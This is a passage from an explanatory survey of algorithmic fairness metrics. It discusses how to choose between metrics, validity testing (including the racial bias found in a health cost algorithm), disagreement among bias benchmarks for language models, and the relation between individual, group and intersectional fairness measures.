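If the loan model has the same error rates as the hiring model, it passes, with 0.80 in each group. A bank would use statistical parity if it had a policy of equal representation, or if it attributed the difference in base rates to past discrimination and wanted to correct for it. The model would then fail, with approval rates of 0.50 and 0.32. A bank that cared most about precision would use a form of sufficiency, and the model would fail with precision of 0.80 and 0.50.

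Equal representation has two meanings in the tree. If ten women and two men apply for a job, an employer could interview two of each, or keep the proportions and interview five women and one man.

As a rule of thumb, Ruf and Detyniecki suggest favouring precision when a positive prediction punishes people and the true positive rate when it helps them. For COMPAS, this rule favours precision, the metric its developer, Northpointe, used to defend it. But Ruf and Detyniecki also point out that new crimes may go undetected. An auditor who distrusts the records for this reason would follow the decision tree to statistical parity before reaching the question about precision. Neither path leads to comparing false positive rates, the basis of ProPublica's case, so the tree can exclude one side of a dispute without anyone having argued against it.

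Barr and colleagues built a rival flowchart from 12 criteria, and its advice differs from that of Ruf and Detyniecki's chart. When base rates differ for no apparent reason, Ruf and Detyniecki recommend statistical parity. Barr and colleagues recommend assessing scores instead of decisions, because they say this avoids distortions from unequal base rates. That is too optimistic, because Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem is about scores. Both teams recommend that lenders emphasise the true positive rate, but Barr and colleagues' reason is that wrong predictions about repayment are costly. A default is a false positive, so this reason supports precision at least as well.

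### Asking the people affected

Experts usually answer these questions on other people's behalf. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) tested a process in which lay people choose the metrics themselves (EARN stands for "explain, ask, review, negotiate"). They recruited 18 people without a background in AI and showed them a credit model trained on the German data, with an interactive tool that explained eight metrics. In individual sessions, participants ranked their three favourite metrics and set tolerances. The researchers then spread people with similar preferences across three teams and asked each team to agree unanimously on what to use.

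Seven participants put conditional statistical parity first, often because they wanted to compare people with similar jobs, savings or credit histories. Six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency, which measures whether similar applicants receive similar predictions. Two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first. Nobody put ordinary statistical parity first, although it is among the metrics researchers use most. The largest gap between groups that participants would accept ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points and averaged about 9.

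The teams negotiated in different ways but reached similar compromises:

- **Team 1** voted to narrow the list. It chose conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness as a second check if someone complained.
- **Team 2** could not agree on a ranking because it accepted only unanimous decisions. It ended up combining conditional statistical parity with both individual metrics.
- **Team 3** held a debate, which two members dominated. It put counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

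The study shows that people without technical training can discuss metrics in detail and give reasons for their choices. One participant noticed, for instance, that age affects credit history, so comparing people with similar histories may be unfair to the young. The study is less convincing as evidence of consensus, because every team resolved its disagreement by keeping both sides' metrics, and the task did not require them to agree on a tolerance. The participants were also all people whom such a model might be used to assess. Lenders, who lose money when borrowers default, might have bargained differently.

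### When a metric matches a just distribution

Agreement does not make a metric right. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) ask when equal numbers across groups amount to a just distribution of benefits and burdens. Their answer depends on why the groups differ and whom a positive decision helps.

According to notes on his talk *21 fairness definitions and their politics* (2019), Narayanan gave three common reasons why base rates differ: faulty measurement, historical prejudice and intrinsic differences. The hiring example is compatible with all three.

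Weerts and colleagues find a good case for statistical parity if the groups would have been equally qualified without unjust circumstances and if everyone the model selects benefits. A job interview may meet the second condition. Preventive treatment with severe side effects does not meet it, because the treatment helps only people who would otherwise become ill. Suppose a disease is more common in group A because people in that group live where nutritious food is hard to get. Treating all groups at the same rate would then deny treatment to people in group A who need it, adding to the injustice.

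Error rates are a poor guide to fairness when the records they are based on are faulty, for example because managers gave women lower appraisal scores than equally good men. Statistical parity may be justified in such cases, but only if we assume something further, such as that men and women actually perform equally well.

Equalised odds is most clearly justified when the records are sound, base rates are equal and the model works less well for one group. When base rates differ, a gap in error rates is harder to interpret. Barr and colleagues repeat an example in which 90% of professional thieves reoffend and 10% of amateurs do. Group 1 has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and group 2 has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. A court that labels every professional "high risk" and every amateur "low risk" gets a false positive rate of 53% for group 1 and 1% for group 2, even though it treats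 each kind of thief identically in both groups.

A metric that is a sound measurement can still do harm as a target. When a model is less accurate for group B than for group A, an algorithm proposed by Hardt and colleagues may achieve equalised odds by randomising some decisions about group A until that group's error rates are as bad as group B's. In medicine, this hurts patients in group A and helps nobody in group B. In hiring, where interviews are limited, an interview that someone in group A loses may at least go to someone in group B. Weerts and colleagues therefore want a justification for training a model to satisfy a metric, separate from the justification for measuring it.

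### Accepting the inconsistency

Dai and Xiao argue that researchers should keep conflicting metrics instead of trying to make them consistent. Their best argument is that each metric represents a view of fairness that some people hold, so dropping it leaves those people unrepresented. They compare fairness to intelligence, which psychologists measure with several tests because no single test captures everything people mean by the word.

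This argument supports keeping several notions of fairness, but not every metric in the literature. An auditor who reports the gap in true positive rates excludes nobody's view of fairness by leaving out the gap in false negative rates, which is redundant. Dai and Xiao concede that inconsistency has no value in itself and must usually be tolerated to have diversity.

They also claim that training a model on conflicting goals makes it more robust, but the evidence for this is weak for fairness. In one of their main examples, an image model that learned two tasks improved with PCGrad. That method is designed to reduce conflict between tasks, so the improvement does not show that conflict helps.

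In *The AI Fairness Myth*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) argue that fairness sometimes requires favouring disadvantaged groups. They draw on John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst off, and Ronald Dworkin, who argued that society should compensate people for bad luck. They also cite a review of 194 studies, 63% of which found that affirmative action improved outcomes for the minorities it was meant to help. They propose identifying the disadvantaged groups, adjusting the system in their favour, and comparing the outcomes with and without the adjustment. They have not yet validated this procedure, and anyone who follows it still has to choose a metric for the comparison.

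### Does "it depends on context" permit anything?

One objection is that a developer can justify almost any metric by appealing to context. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that most models can count as both fair and unfair, so a developer and a regulator could reach opposite but defensible verdicts. Ruf and Detyniecki say that even in their own worked example, other answers and outcomes are possible. A bank could also calculate every metric, pick one that its model passes, and then find a path through the decision tree that leads to that metric.

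Defenders reply that the reasons can be written down and challenged. The online version of the Fairness Compass lets a team mark its path and record why it took each branch. Dai and Xiao propose explicit tolerances and a "Metric Provenance Sheet", which would explain what each metric measures, whose values it reflects and what it leaves out. This answer is reasonable if people outside the organisation can read the record and somebody has the power to reject it.

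In the loan example, the bank chose equal opportunity partly because it "sees who repays". A regulator could challenge this reason because the bank sees repayment only for the people it approved, so it cannot calculate the true positive rate without estimating the missing outcomes. The bank can calculate precision from the approved borrowers alone, and the model fails on that measure.

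## The case for defining what is measured first

The bank in the loan example can't calculate a true positive rate until it decides who counts as creditworthy. Nobody can observe creditworthiness directly, so the bank looks at repayment, which also depends on whether a borrower falls ill or loses a job. Social scientists call an unobservable quality like creditworthiness a construct, and the procedure that turns it into a number its operationalisation. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms that fairness researchers study come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation.

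Fairness is also a construct, and Jacobs and Wallach call it "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways depending on the context. A formula can express one of these understandings but cannot show that it is the right one. Jacobs and Wallach therefore think that many arguments about metrics are really arguments about values, and that stating them mathematically makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

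This fits the COMPAS dispute well, because more data could not have settled whether equal precision or equal error rates mattered more. Other disputes are more technical. For example, two auditors who both want equal error rates may disagree about how to estimate missing outcomes, and better records could show who is right.

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute also measured reoffending as a new arrest within two years. If the police wrongly arrest a defendant, he counts as a reoffender, and his "high risk" label counts as a correct prediction. If he commits a crime and the police never find out, the same label counts as a false positive. Wherever the police treat Black and white people differently, both the error rates and the precision will be wrong.

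Jacobs and Wallach add that metrics based on equality between groups assess only the system, not the society around it. The hiring model from the first section meets equalised odds whether or not rejected applicants can find out why they were rejected. Being able to find out matters to anyone who thinks of fairness as a fair procedure. The groups also need defining, because people understand race and gender differently across cultures and over time. Jacobs and Wallach prefer to let people report their own group, and warn that inferring it from other data is likely to cause harm.

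### Testing a metric as a measurement

Social scientists judge a measurement by its reliability (whether it gives the same result when nothing has changed) and its validity (whether it captures the intended construct). Jacobs and Wallach describe one test of reliability and seven of validity. They illustrate these tests mostly with other measures, such as the scores that US school districts use to rate teachers. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

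The table applies the tests to a fairness metric, the gap in true positive rates. In this example, an employer uses this gap to check whether qualified applicants in both groups have the same chance of an interview, and relies on managers' appraisals to decide who was qualified.

| Test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the number stay the same when nothing has changed? | With few qualified applicants, the gap moves by chance |
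| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | The gap is 0 for a model that rejects everyone |
| Content validity | Does the metric cover the whole construct and nothing else? | The gap ignores how the model treats unqualified applicants |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with validated measures of the same thing? | Sending in matched CVs that differ only in the applicant's group should reveal a similar gap |
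| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else? | If managers call only the very best people in group B "qualified", the gap partly reflects their strictness |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that the calculation did not use? | A large gap should predict that many rejected applicants from the disadvantaged group do well in similar jobs elsewhere |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the results support well-founded expectations? | The gap should grow if someone deliberately trains the model on prejudiced decisions |
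| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the number? | Managers could change the gap by changing whom they call qualified |

Reliability is a problem even if the hiring model's true positive rate is really 0.80 in both groups, because a new batch of 200 applicants could easily show a gap of 0.1 in either direction. An employer who checked every month might see a gap favouring group A in May and one favouring group B in June, even though nobody had changed the model.

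Content validity requires designers to say which understanding of a contested construct they are using, include the right quantities, and combine them correctly. The average odds difference in AI Fairness 360 uses the right quantities for equalised odds, which are the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates. But it averages them, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

It helps to know whether a metric has failed a test of validity or of reliability. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), which applies these ideas to language processing, points out that a measure with poor validity for one kind of bias may still work well for another. If a measure is unreliable, researchers may be able to keep their theory of the construct and look for better ways to observe it.

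### When cost stood in for need

The US health care model mentioned earlier, which predicted patients' costs, shows how a metric can produce a reassuring result for the wrong construct. Hospitals used it to choose patients for a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

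*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the model's scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The model did not use race as an input.

| Compared at the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
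|---|---|---|
| Average cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the cut-off for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The model was well calibrated for both groups when measured against cost, but not when measured against health, because Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. This was because Black patients cost, on average, $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes of this cost gap, including difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases.

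To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Statistical parity would have been misleading here. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so the model selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. On this metric, the model appears to favour Black patients, and equalising the rates would have reduced their share of places to 11.9%. In the simulation, the rates would have been about 12% for Black patients and 2% for white patients. Jacobs and Wallach cite the low share of Black patients among those selected as a warning sign, but recognising it as one requires knowing how much sicker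 the Black patients were.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because doctors can record only what they have diagnosed, and people with less access to care are likely to have more undiagnosed illness. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure, for example, was 5.7 mmHg higher. The conclusion is much stronger because several measures with different weaknesses gave the same result.

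The researchers then trained three new models, changing only the outcome to predict: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. But Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total cost model and 26.7% under the chronic conditions model. The main drawback was that the patients the chronic conditions model flagged accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those the total cost model flagged.

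A hospital that mainly wanted to save money could defend using cost as the measure, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of the programme's purpose. But the model's stated target was need, which cost measured poorly. Doctors did little to correct the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

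### Defining unfairness for a language model

An auditor can compare a hiring decision or a cost prediction with a later outcome. But when a language model writes a story about a janitor, there is no correct story to compare it with, and it is often unclear whom the text might help or harm. *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) argues that researchers often go straight from a vague aim, such as measuring stereotypes, to a formula.

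They divide measurement into four steps, following earlier work by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues:

1. **Contextualise:** state what to measure, in which outputs and for which people.
2. **Systematise:** turn that aim into an explicit definition with parts that someone can measure.
3. **Operationalise:** write the procedures for labelling and scoring outputs.
4. **Apply:** run those procedures on a set of data.

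Their proposal concerns the second step. It relies on a principle from political philosophy called fair equality of chances, under which people with equal claims to a benefit should have equal prospects of getting it. The designer first names the harm or benefit, b. Next come the "morally decisive" factors, d, which justify treating people differently, such as need or merit. Last are the "morally arbitrary" factors, s, which should make no difference. The system is fair if, for every level of d and any two groups s and s′:

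F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

F is the distribution of the harm or benefit, so equal averages are not enough to satisfy the formula. The formula has the same structure as Castelnovo and colleagues' general form, but it covers any harm or benefit, not only decisions.

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about chest pain. The benefit is advice to seek urgent care when the symptoms call for it. Symptoms, age and medical history are decisive, and the user's dialect is arbitrary. The chatbot is unfair under this definition if it recommends urgent care in 90% of its replies to people who write in standard English, but in 70% of its replies to people who describe the same symptoms in another dialect. Sex is harder to classify, because heart attacks can cause different symptoms in women. Two designers who classified sex differently would get different results from the same replies, but they would know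 that their classifications caused the difference.

No one can test every use of a chatbot, so Truong and colleagues also advise designers to set priorities by how common and severe each harm is and who bears it. They want people from the affected communities to help make these decisions.

The framework has been applied to three well-known measures of stereotyping. Marked Personas identifies words that distinguish descriptions of one group from those of a dominant group. Counterfactual Sentiment Bias changes one detail in a prompt, for example from "baker" to "accountant", and compares how positive the resulting texts are. Psycholinguistic Norms averages emotion scores psychologists have given to individual words. The three results are on different scales, and nobody has explained how to combine them or how large a difference should cause concern.

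All three measures also assume that nothing justifies a difference between groups, and two of them include occupations among the groups they compare. A model that writes a gloomier story about a janitor's day than about an office worker's would therefore look biased. The gloom might be a demeaning stereotype or reflect low pay and long hours, and the score doesn't show which. Truong and colleagues also cite work by Angelina Wang and colleagues, who tested whether models recognise when groups should be treated differently and got results that contradict those of popular fairness benchmarks.

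The framework is good at exposing hidden assumptions, but there is limited evidence that it leads to better metrics. Truong and colleagues analysed existing measures on paper, but did not build a new one or test whether designers who follow their steps produce more valid measures.

### Do bias benchmarks agree with one another?

A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank language models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks that did not rank the models reliably, then calculated rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse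 of the other.

Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, correlated fairly well with each other, but the average correlation between benchmarks for the same safety concept was 0.29 lower. Bias benchmarks had some of the weakest correlations, many of them near or below zero.

The researchers also compared scores for racial and gender bias. If these are real and distinct traits, gender scores from two benchmarks should agree more than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Instead, scores for different groups from the same benchmark had an average correlation 0.72 higher than scores for the same group from different benchmarks. A model's position in a ranking of "gender bias" therefore depended more on which benchmark was used than on whether the test was about gender.

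Two benchmarks seemed to measure something other than bias:

- **BBQ** asks multiple-choice questions such as who is strong, after saying only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that the text does not say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).
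- **DecodingTrust's fairness test** gives a model facts about a person, including race and sex, and asks whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score measures how far the answers are from statistical parity. This score correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, by 0.14, and the relationship with knowledge was negative. One possible reason is that a model that knows more about real income gaps reproduces them in its answers.

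The BBQ result matters because developers rely on the benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result reported for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. If rankings on BBQ mostly follow reasoning ability, a developer could report progress on bias just by releasing a more capable model.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that any one benchmark is invalid. Answering a question with a stereotype and predicting lower incomes for women may be separate problems that researchers call by the same name, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that many safety concepts may have several dimensions. They also did not adjust for general ability, which affects scores on many benchmarks and may explain part of the BBQ result. But the main findings about bias benchmarks were the same for models released before and after October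 2024. At the least, a single benchmark score is poor evidence about "bias" in general.

The number of models is a strength of this study. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) compared rankings of only five models for gender and nationality bias. With five models, the correlation between two rankings is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if they match perfectly or are exact opposites.

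Agreement between measures can also be misleading. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) introduces a measure called BiasLens and supports it by showing that it agrees with older measures. Its correlation with one of them was close to 1 on two of Google's Gemma models and 0.71 on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. This agreement is useful evidence only if the older measures are valid, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a new measure with unvalidated ones can create false confidence. For example, two measures of health need that both relied on health care costs would have agreed even if costs were a poor measure of need.

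None of these comparisons shows whether a benchmark predicts harm in use. To test that, researchers would have to compare benchmark scores with what happens to users, for example by checking whether models that rank well on bias benchmarks give equally good medical advice to people who write in different dialects.

### Equal performance or an adequate minimum

People can disagree about metrics even when they accept the same data and outcome. Suppose a hospital is choosing between three models that detect cancer and considers any detection rate below 0.78 unacceptable.

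| Model | Cancers detected in group A | Cancers detected in group B | Gap | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |

If fairness means equal performance, models 2 and 3 are equally fair and model 1 is unfair. If it means an adequate minimum for everyone, models 1 and 2 pass and model 3 fails. If it means doing as much as possible for the worst-off group, model 1 is best. All of these numbers are correct, so the hospital cannot choose between the models by improving its measurements.

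Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell object to "levelling down", in which developers achieve equality by making some or all groups worse off. Replacing model 1 with model 2 would be an example, because the hospital would miss 12 more cancers per 100 in group A and 4 more in group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that developers should instead set minimum standards and improve performance for any group that falls short. Matos and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about this, partly because some expect a model's performance to vary naturally between groups.

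The argument against levelling down is persuasive for cancer detection, but less so for scarce opportunities such as job interviews. A minimum standard can also permit too large a gap between groups. A model that detected 99% of cancers in men and 79% in women would meet any minimum of 79% or lower, yet women could reasonably ask why its developers hadn't improved detection for them further. A gap may also be the first sign that developers collected too little data about one group.

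Someone also has to set the minimum. Truong and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that produces offensive content 1% of the time might be acceptable as a general assistant but not as mental health support. A gap has good content validity for people who understand fairness as equality, but poor validity for those who understand it as adequate treatment.

### Whether validation is worth the time

Developers might object that this testing is slow and won't settle disagreements about fairness. Jacobs and Wallach concede that the tests can be time-consuming, but reply that ignoring them risks "creating a world that we do not wish to live in". That risk is a reason to do some validation, but it doesn't tell developers how much is enough when time is limited.

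Some checks require fewer resources than the objection suggests. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips, but they published their results, so the designer of a new bias benchmark could run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings with relatively little computing. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returns to the health care case and tests a method for choosing the least biased outcome to predict, using records from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. One paper, *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), examines both the reliability and several kinds of validity of a measure of how far search results convey gender stereotypes.

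The second half of the objection is harder to answer. Validity is a matter of degree, with no fixed threshold, so a company that dislikes a result can always ask for more validation. Defenders of this approach also do not promise agreement. Jacobs and Wallach ask designers to say which understanding of fairness they are using, without requiring everyone to share it, and Truong and colleagues say their framework does not resolve moral disagreements.

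People can show that a metric fails by its users' own standards without agreeing on what fairness is. One health care model, for example, was supposed to identify patients with complex needs. Once someone had compared its scores with patients' health, people with very different views of fairness could all accept that it did not work equally well for Black and white patients.

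## Whether group, individual and intersectional measures are different kinds

Surveys usually divide fairness metrics into group metrics, which compare statistics such as selection rates, and individual metrics, which check whether similar people receive similar results. Some add intersectional metrics, which compare groups formed by combining attributes. If these are different kinds of measure, an auditor who uses only one kind will miss faults the others can find. But they may be the same calculation applied to larger or smaller sets of people. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025), for example, describes group and individual fairness as two levels of granularity.

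### Individual fairness depends on a distance

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave individual fairness its standard form, the distance condition introduced earlier. Two people's chances of each outcome may differ by no more than d, which measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision.

The condition uses chances because a sharp cut-off would usually violate it. Suppose d is the difference between two applicants' scores. The hiring model from the first section interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, so an applicant with 0.51 is certain to get an interview and one with 0.49 has no chance. The distance between their chances is 1, but d is only 0.02. A lottery in which each applicant's chance of an interview equalled their score would satisfy the condition.

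Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness because they thought statistical parity still allowed unfair treatment. An employer could satisfy parity by deliberately interviewing weak candidates from a minority, then use their poor performance to justify discrimination. Parity for a whole group also does not guarantee parity for the smaller groups within it.

The condition doesn't constrain anything until someone chooses d. In each row of the table, the distance between all other pairs of people is 1.

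| Distance | What the condition requires |
|---|---|
| 0 between any two people | Everyone has the same chance, which guarantees statistical parity |
| 0 between people with the same true outcome | All qualified people have one chance and all unqualified people have another, which guarantees equalised odds |
| 0 between people who differ only in the sensitive attribute | Changing only that attribute makes no difference |
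| 0 between a person and their counterfactual self | Counterfactual fairness |
| 1 between any two people | Nothing |

*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes the third and fourth choices, and calls the third too permissive because other inputs, such as a postcode, can stand in for ethnicity. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) nevertheless presents Dwork and colleagues' condition as a rule about people with similar non-sensitive attributes. Dwork and colleagues did not restrict d in this way, and they warned that ignoring group membership can cause errors. In one of their examples, the most talented students in one culture study engineering, while those in another study finance. An organisation that ignored culture and recruited only from finance would choose the wrong people from the first culture.

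The distance also determines how unequal the groups' results may be. Dwork and colleagues proved that, if no distance exceeds 1, the largest gap in selection rates that the condition permits is the "earthmover distance" between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for that group to match the other. In the hiring example, 50% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified. With the distance in the second row, 30 of the 100 people in group A would have to move a distance of 1, so the limit is 0.30, which is also the gap a perfect model has. If the designer put qualified and unqualified people only 0.1 apart, the limit would fall to 0.03.

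Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the distance, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. In his 2026 lecture notes, de Raaij still describes choosing the distance as difficult. He also describes envy-freeness, which needs no distance and requires that nobody would prefer another person's chances to their own. This suits online advertising, where people want different things. But almost every loan applicant wants the loan, so envy-freeness would require the bank to give them all the same chance.

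Another objection is that the condition does not account for merit. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) imagine a fair model that decides which defendants to release before trial. Reversing all its decisions would leave the distances between people's results unchanged, so the reversed model would also count as fair, even if it released only the defendants who went on to break the terms of their release.

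The difficulty of choosing a distance may help explain why individual metrics are rare in health care. *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* says this difficulty often limits their practical use. Of the 63 metrics that Matos and colleagues found, only two compare individuals, and neither checks predictions against true outcomes. These figures cover metrics that researchers have proposed and do not show how often hospitals use them. AALIM is a project that helps heart doctors find similar past patients from scans, heart sounds and medical reports. Dwork and colleagues thought it could be a starting point for a medical distance, but it did not supply one.

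### Does individual fairness conflict with group fairness?

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that apparent conflicts between the two are really disagreements about why the groups differ, and that each explanation can support either type of measure. In the paper's opening example, an employer adjusts a hiring model because it favours men, and a man who does not get an interview then complains that women with very similar qualifications did. Researchers often present such cases as a trade-off between group and individual fairness.

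| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Distance based on the records as they are | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Distance adjusted for group membership | Statistical parity |

Suppose a college concludes that adversity lowers group A's scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, by an average of 100 points. It could then treat an applicant from group A who scored 1500 as similar to one from group B who scored 1600. A rejected applicant from group B who scored 1550 could then complain that the college had passed over a better candidate only if he disputed the adjustment. Dwork and colleagues had also suggested adjusting the distance between individuals in this way.

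Binns adds that individual fairness in effect treats people as members of very small groups rather than as individuals, because everyone with the same recorded features receives the same result. A judge who considered each case on its own merits might look at facts missing from the model's data.

Some combinations of measures conflict, as Binns acknowledges. For instance, an unadjusted distance and statistical parity reflect opposite views about the cause of the gap. But two group measures can conflict for the same reason, as in the dispute over COMPAS.

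The argument works perfectly in the college example if adversity lowers every score in group A by 100 points and the groups are otherwise alike. Adding 100 points to group A's scores then makes the two sets of scores match, and a single cut-off admits equal shares of both groups while treating similar applicants alike. But disadvantage varies within each group. A wealthy applicant from group A might receive the 100 points without facing much adversity, while a poor applicant from group B would receive nothing, so the college could achieve statistical parity and still misjudge both applicants.

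The measures in the first row of the table can also disagree, even though both are based on the assumption that the records are fair. Suppose a model gives everyone in group A a score of 0.5, the share of the group that is qualified, but scores people in group B accurately from their records. The model passes the group measure because it is calibrated in both groups. It fails the individual measure because an applicant from group A with an excellent record scores 0.5, while one from group B with the same record might score 0.9.

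Individual fairness and statistical parity can conflict more sharply when the distance between people is fixed. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, almost everyone in a minority has poor credit, and the distance between people with good and poor credit is large. A lender that wants to satisfy both measures has to treat nearly everyone alike, which makes its credit information useless. Binns could reply that the lender has not decided whether credit records are a fair basis for comparison. This is convincing in principle, but the lender still needs both measures because each can reveal a fault that the other misses.

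### One index for people and groups

Speicher and colleagues designed a measure that covers both individuals and groups. They give each person a benefit equal to one plus the prediction minus the true outcome. This gives the same values as the benefit in AI Fairness 360's Theil index.

| Decision | Benefit | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved interview | 2 | 10 people | 16 people |
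| Correct decision | 1 | 80 people | 80 people |
| Undeserved rejection | 0 | 10 people | 4 people |
| Average benefit | | 1.00 | 1.12 |

They then measure how unequal the benefits are with the generalised entropy index, which economists use for incomes. With an exponent of 2, n people and an average benefit of μ, it is:

E = (1 / 2n) × the sum over all people of [(b / μ)² − 1]

For the hiring model, the steps are:

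1. The average benefit is (26 × 2 + 160 × 1 + 14 × 0) / 200 = 1.06.
2. The average squared benefit is (26 × 4 + 160 × 1 + 14 × 0) / 200 = 1.32.
3. Total inequality is ½ × (1.32 / 1.06² − 1) = 0.087.
4. To find the part between the groups, replace each person's benefit with their group's average. The average square is now (1.00² + 1.12²) / 2 = 1.1272, and the index is ½ × (1.1272 / 1.06² − 1) = 0.0016.
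5. The remaining 0.086 is inequality within the groups.

Less than 2% of the inequality therefore lies between the groups. Speicher and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a model on the COMPAS data. As they varied its cut-off, total inequality reached almost 0.6, but the part between groups never rose above about 0.01. They also trained models to reduce the gap in false negative rates between white defendants and others. Inequality among white defendants rose, and at some settings total inequality rose too. A developer who measures only the gap between groups could miss these increases.

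A gap between groups can still matter when it accounts for a small share of total inequality. If getting an interview counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, total inequality in the hiring model is 0.72, of which only 0.024, or about 3%, lies between groups. Yet group A's selection rate is more than 1.5 times group B's. The between-group share is small because yes-or-no decisions create large differences between individuals, which make up most of the total.

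The choice of benefit also affects which group appears worse off. Group B has the lower selection rate, but it does better under Speicher and colleagues' definition of benefit because its members receive more undeserved interviews and fewer undeserved rejections.

Careless decisions can also improve the index. If the employer interviewed all 200 applicants, total inequality would fall by half to 0.042, although 130 of them are unqualified. If it rejected everyone, total inequality would rise to 0.27. Undeserved interviews raise the average benefit, so they add less to the index than undeserved rejections do. Speicher and colleagues show that the fairest model by their index can be much less accurate than the most accurate one.

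"A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness" uses "individual unfairness" to mean total inequality, but its idea of individual fairness differs from Dwork and colleagues'. A perfect hiring model gives everyone a benefit of 1, so the inequality index is 0. But suppose a qualified and an unqualified applicant are almost alike under Dwork and colleagues' distance d. The model would be certain to interview the first and reject the second, which violates their condition that similar people be treated similarly. In this case the index agrees with equalised odds, a group notion, and disagrees with the best-known individual notion.

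The index provides a continuous scale between group and individual measures. Speicher and colleagues prove that dividing the population into finer groups never reduces the between-group part of the inequality. When every person is a separate group, that part equals the total inequality. Groups that combine several attributes fall between single-attribute groups and individuals on this scale.

### Fair on each attribute, unfair on the combination

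Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show with a simple example why combinations matter. Suppose that a population contains equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and that a model makes these selections:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people selected | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White people selected | 0% | 100% | 50% |
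| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a model rejects every Black woman and every white man, an auditor who compares men with women, and then Black people with white people, can find no gap. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one side.

The table below applies several measures to the hiring model and to this example. The columns use the same formulas and differ only in their groups.

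| Measure of selection rates | Hiring model, A and B | Example by sex or by race | Example by sex and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |
| Worst-case ratio | 0.64 | 1 | 0 |
| Subgroup fairness | 0.045 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Differential fairness | 0.45 | 0 | Infinite |
| Between-group inequality, with selection as the benefit | 0.024 | 0 | 0.50 |

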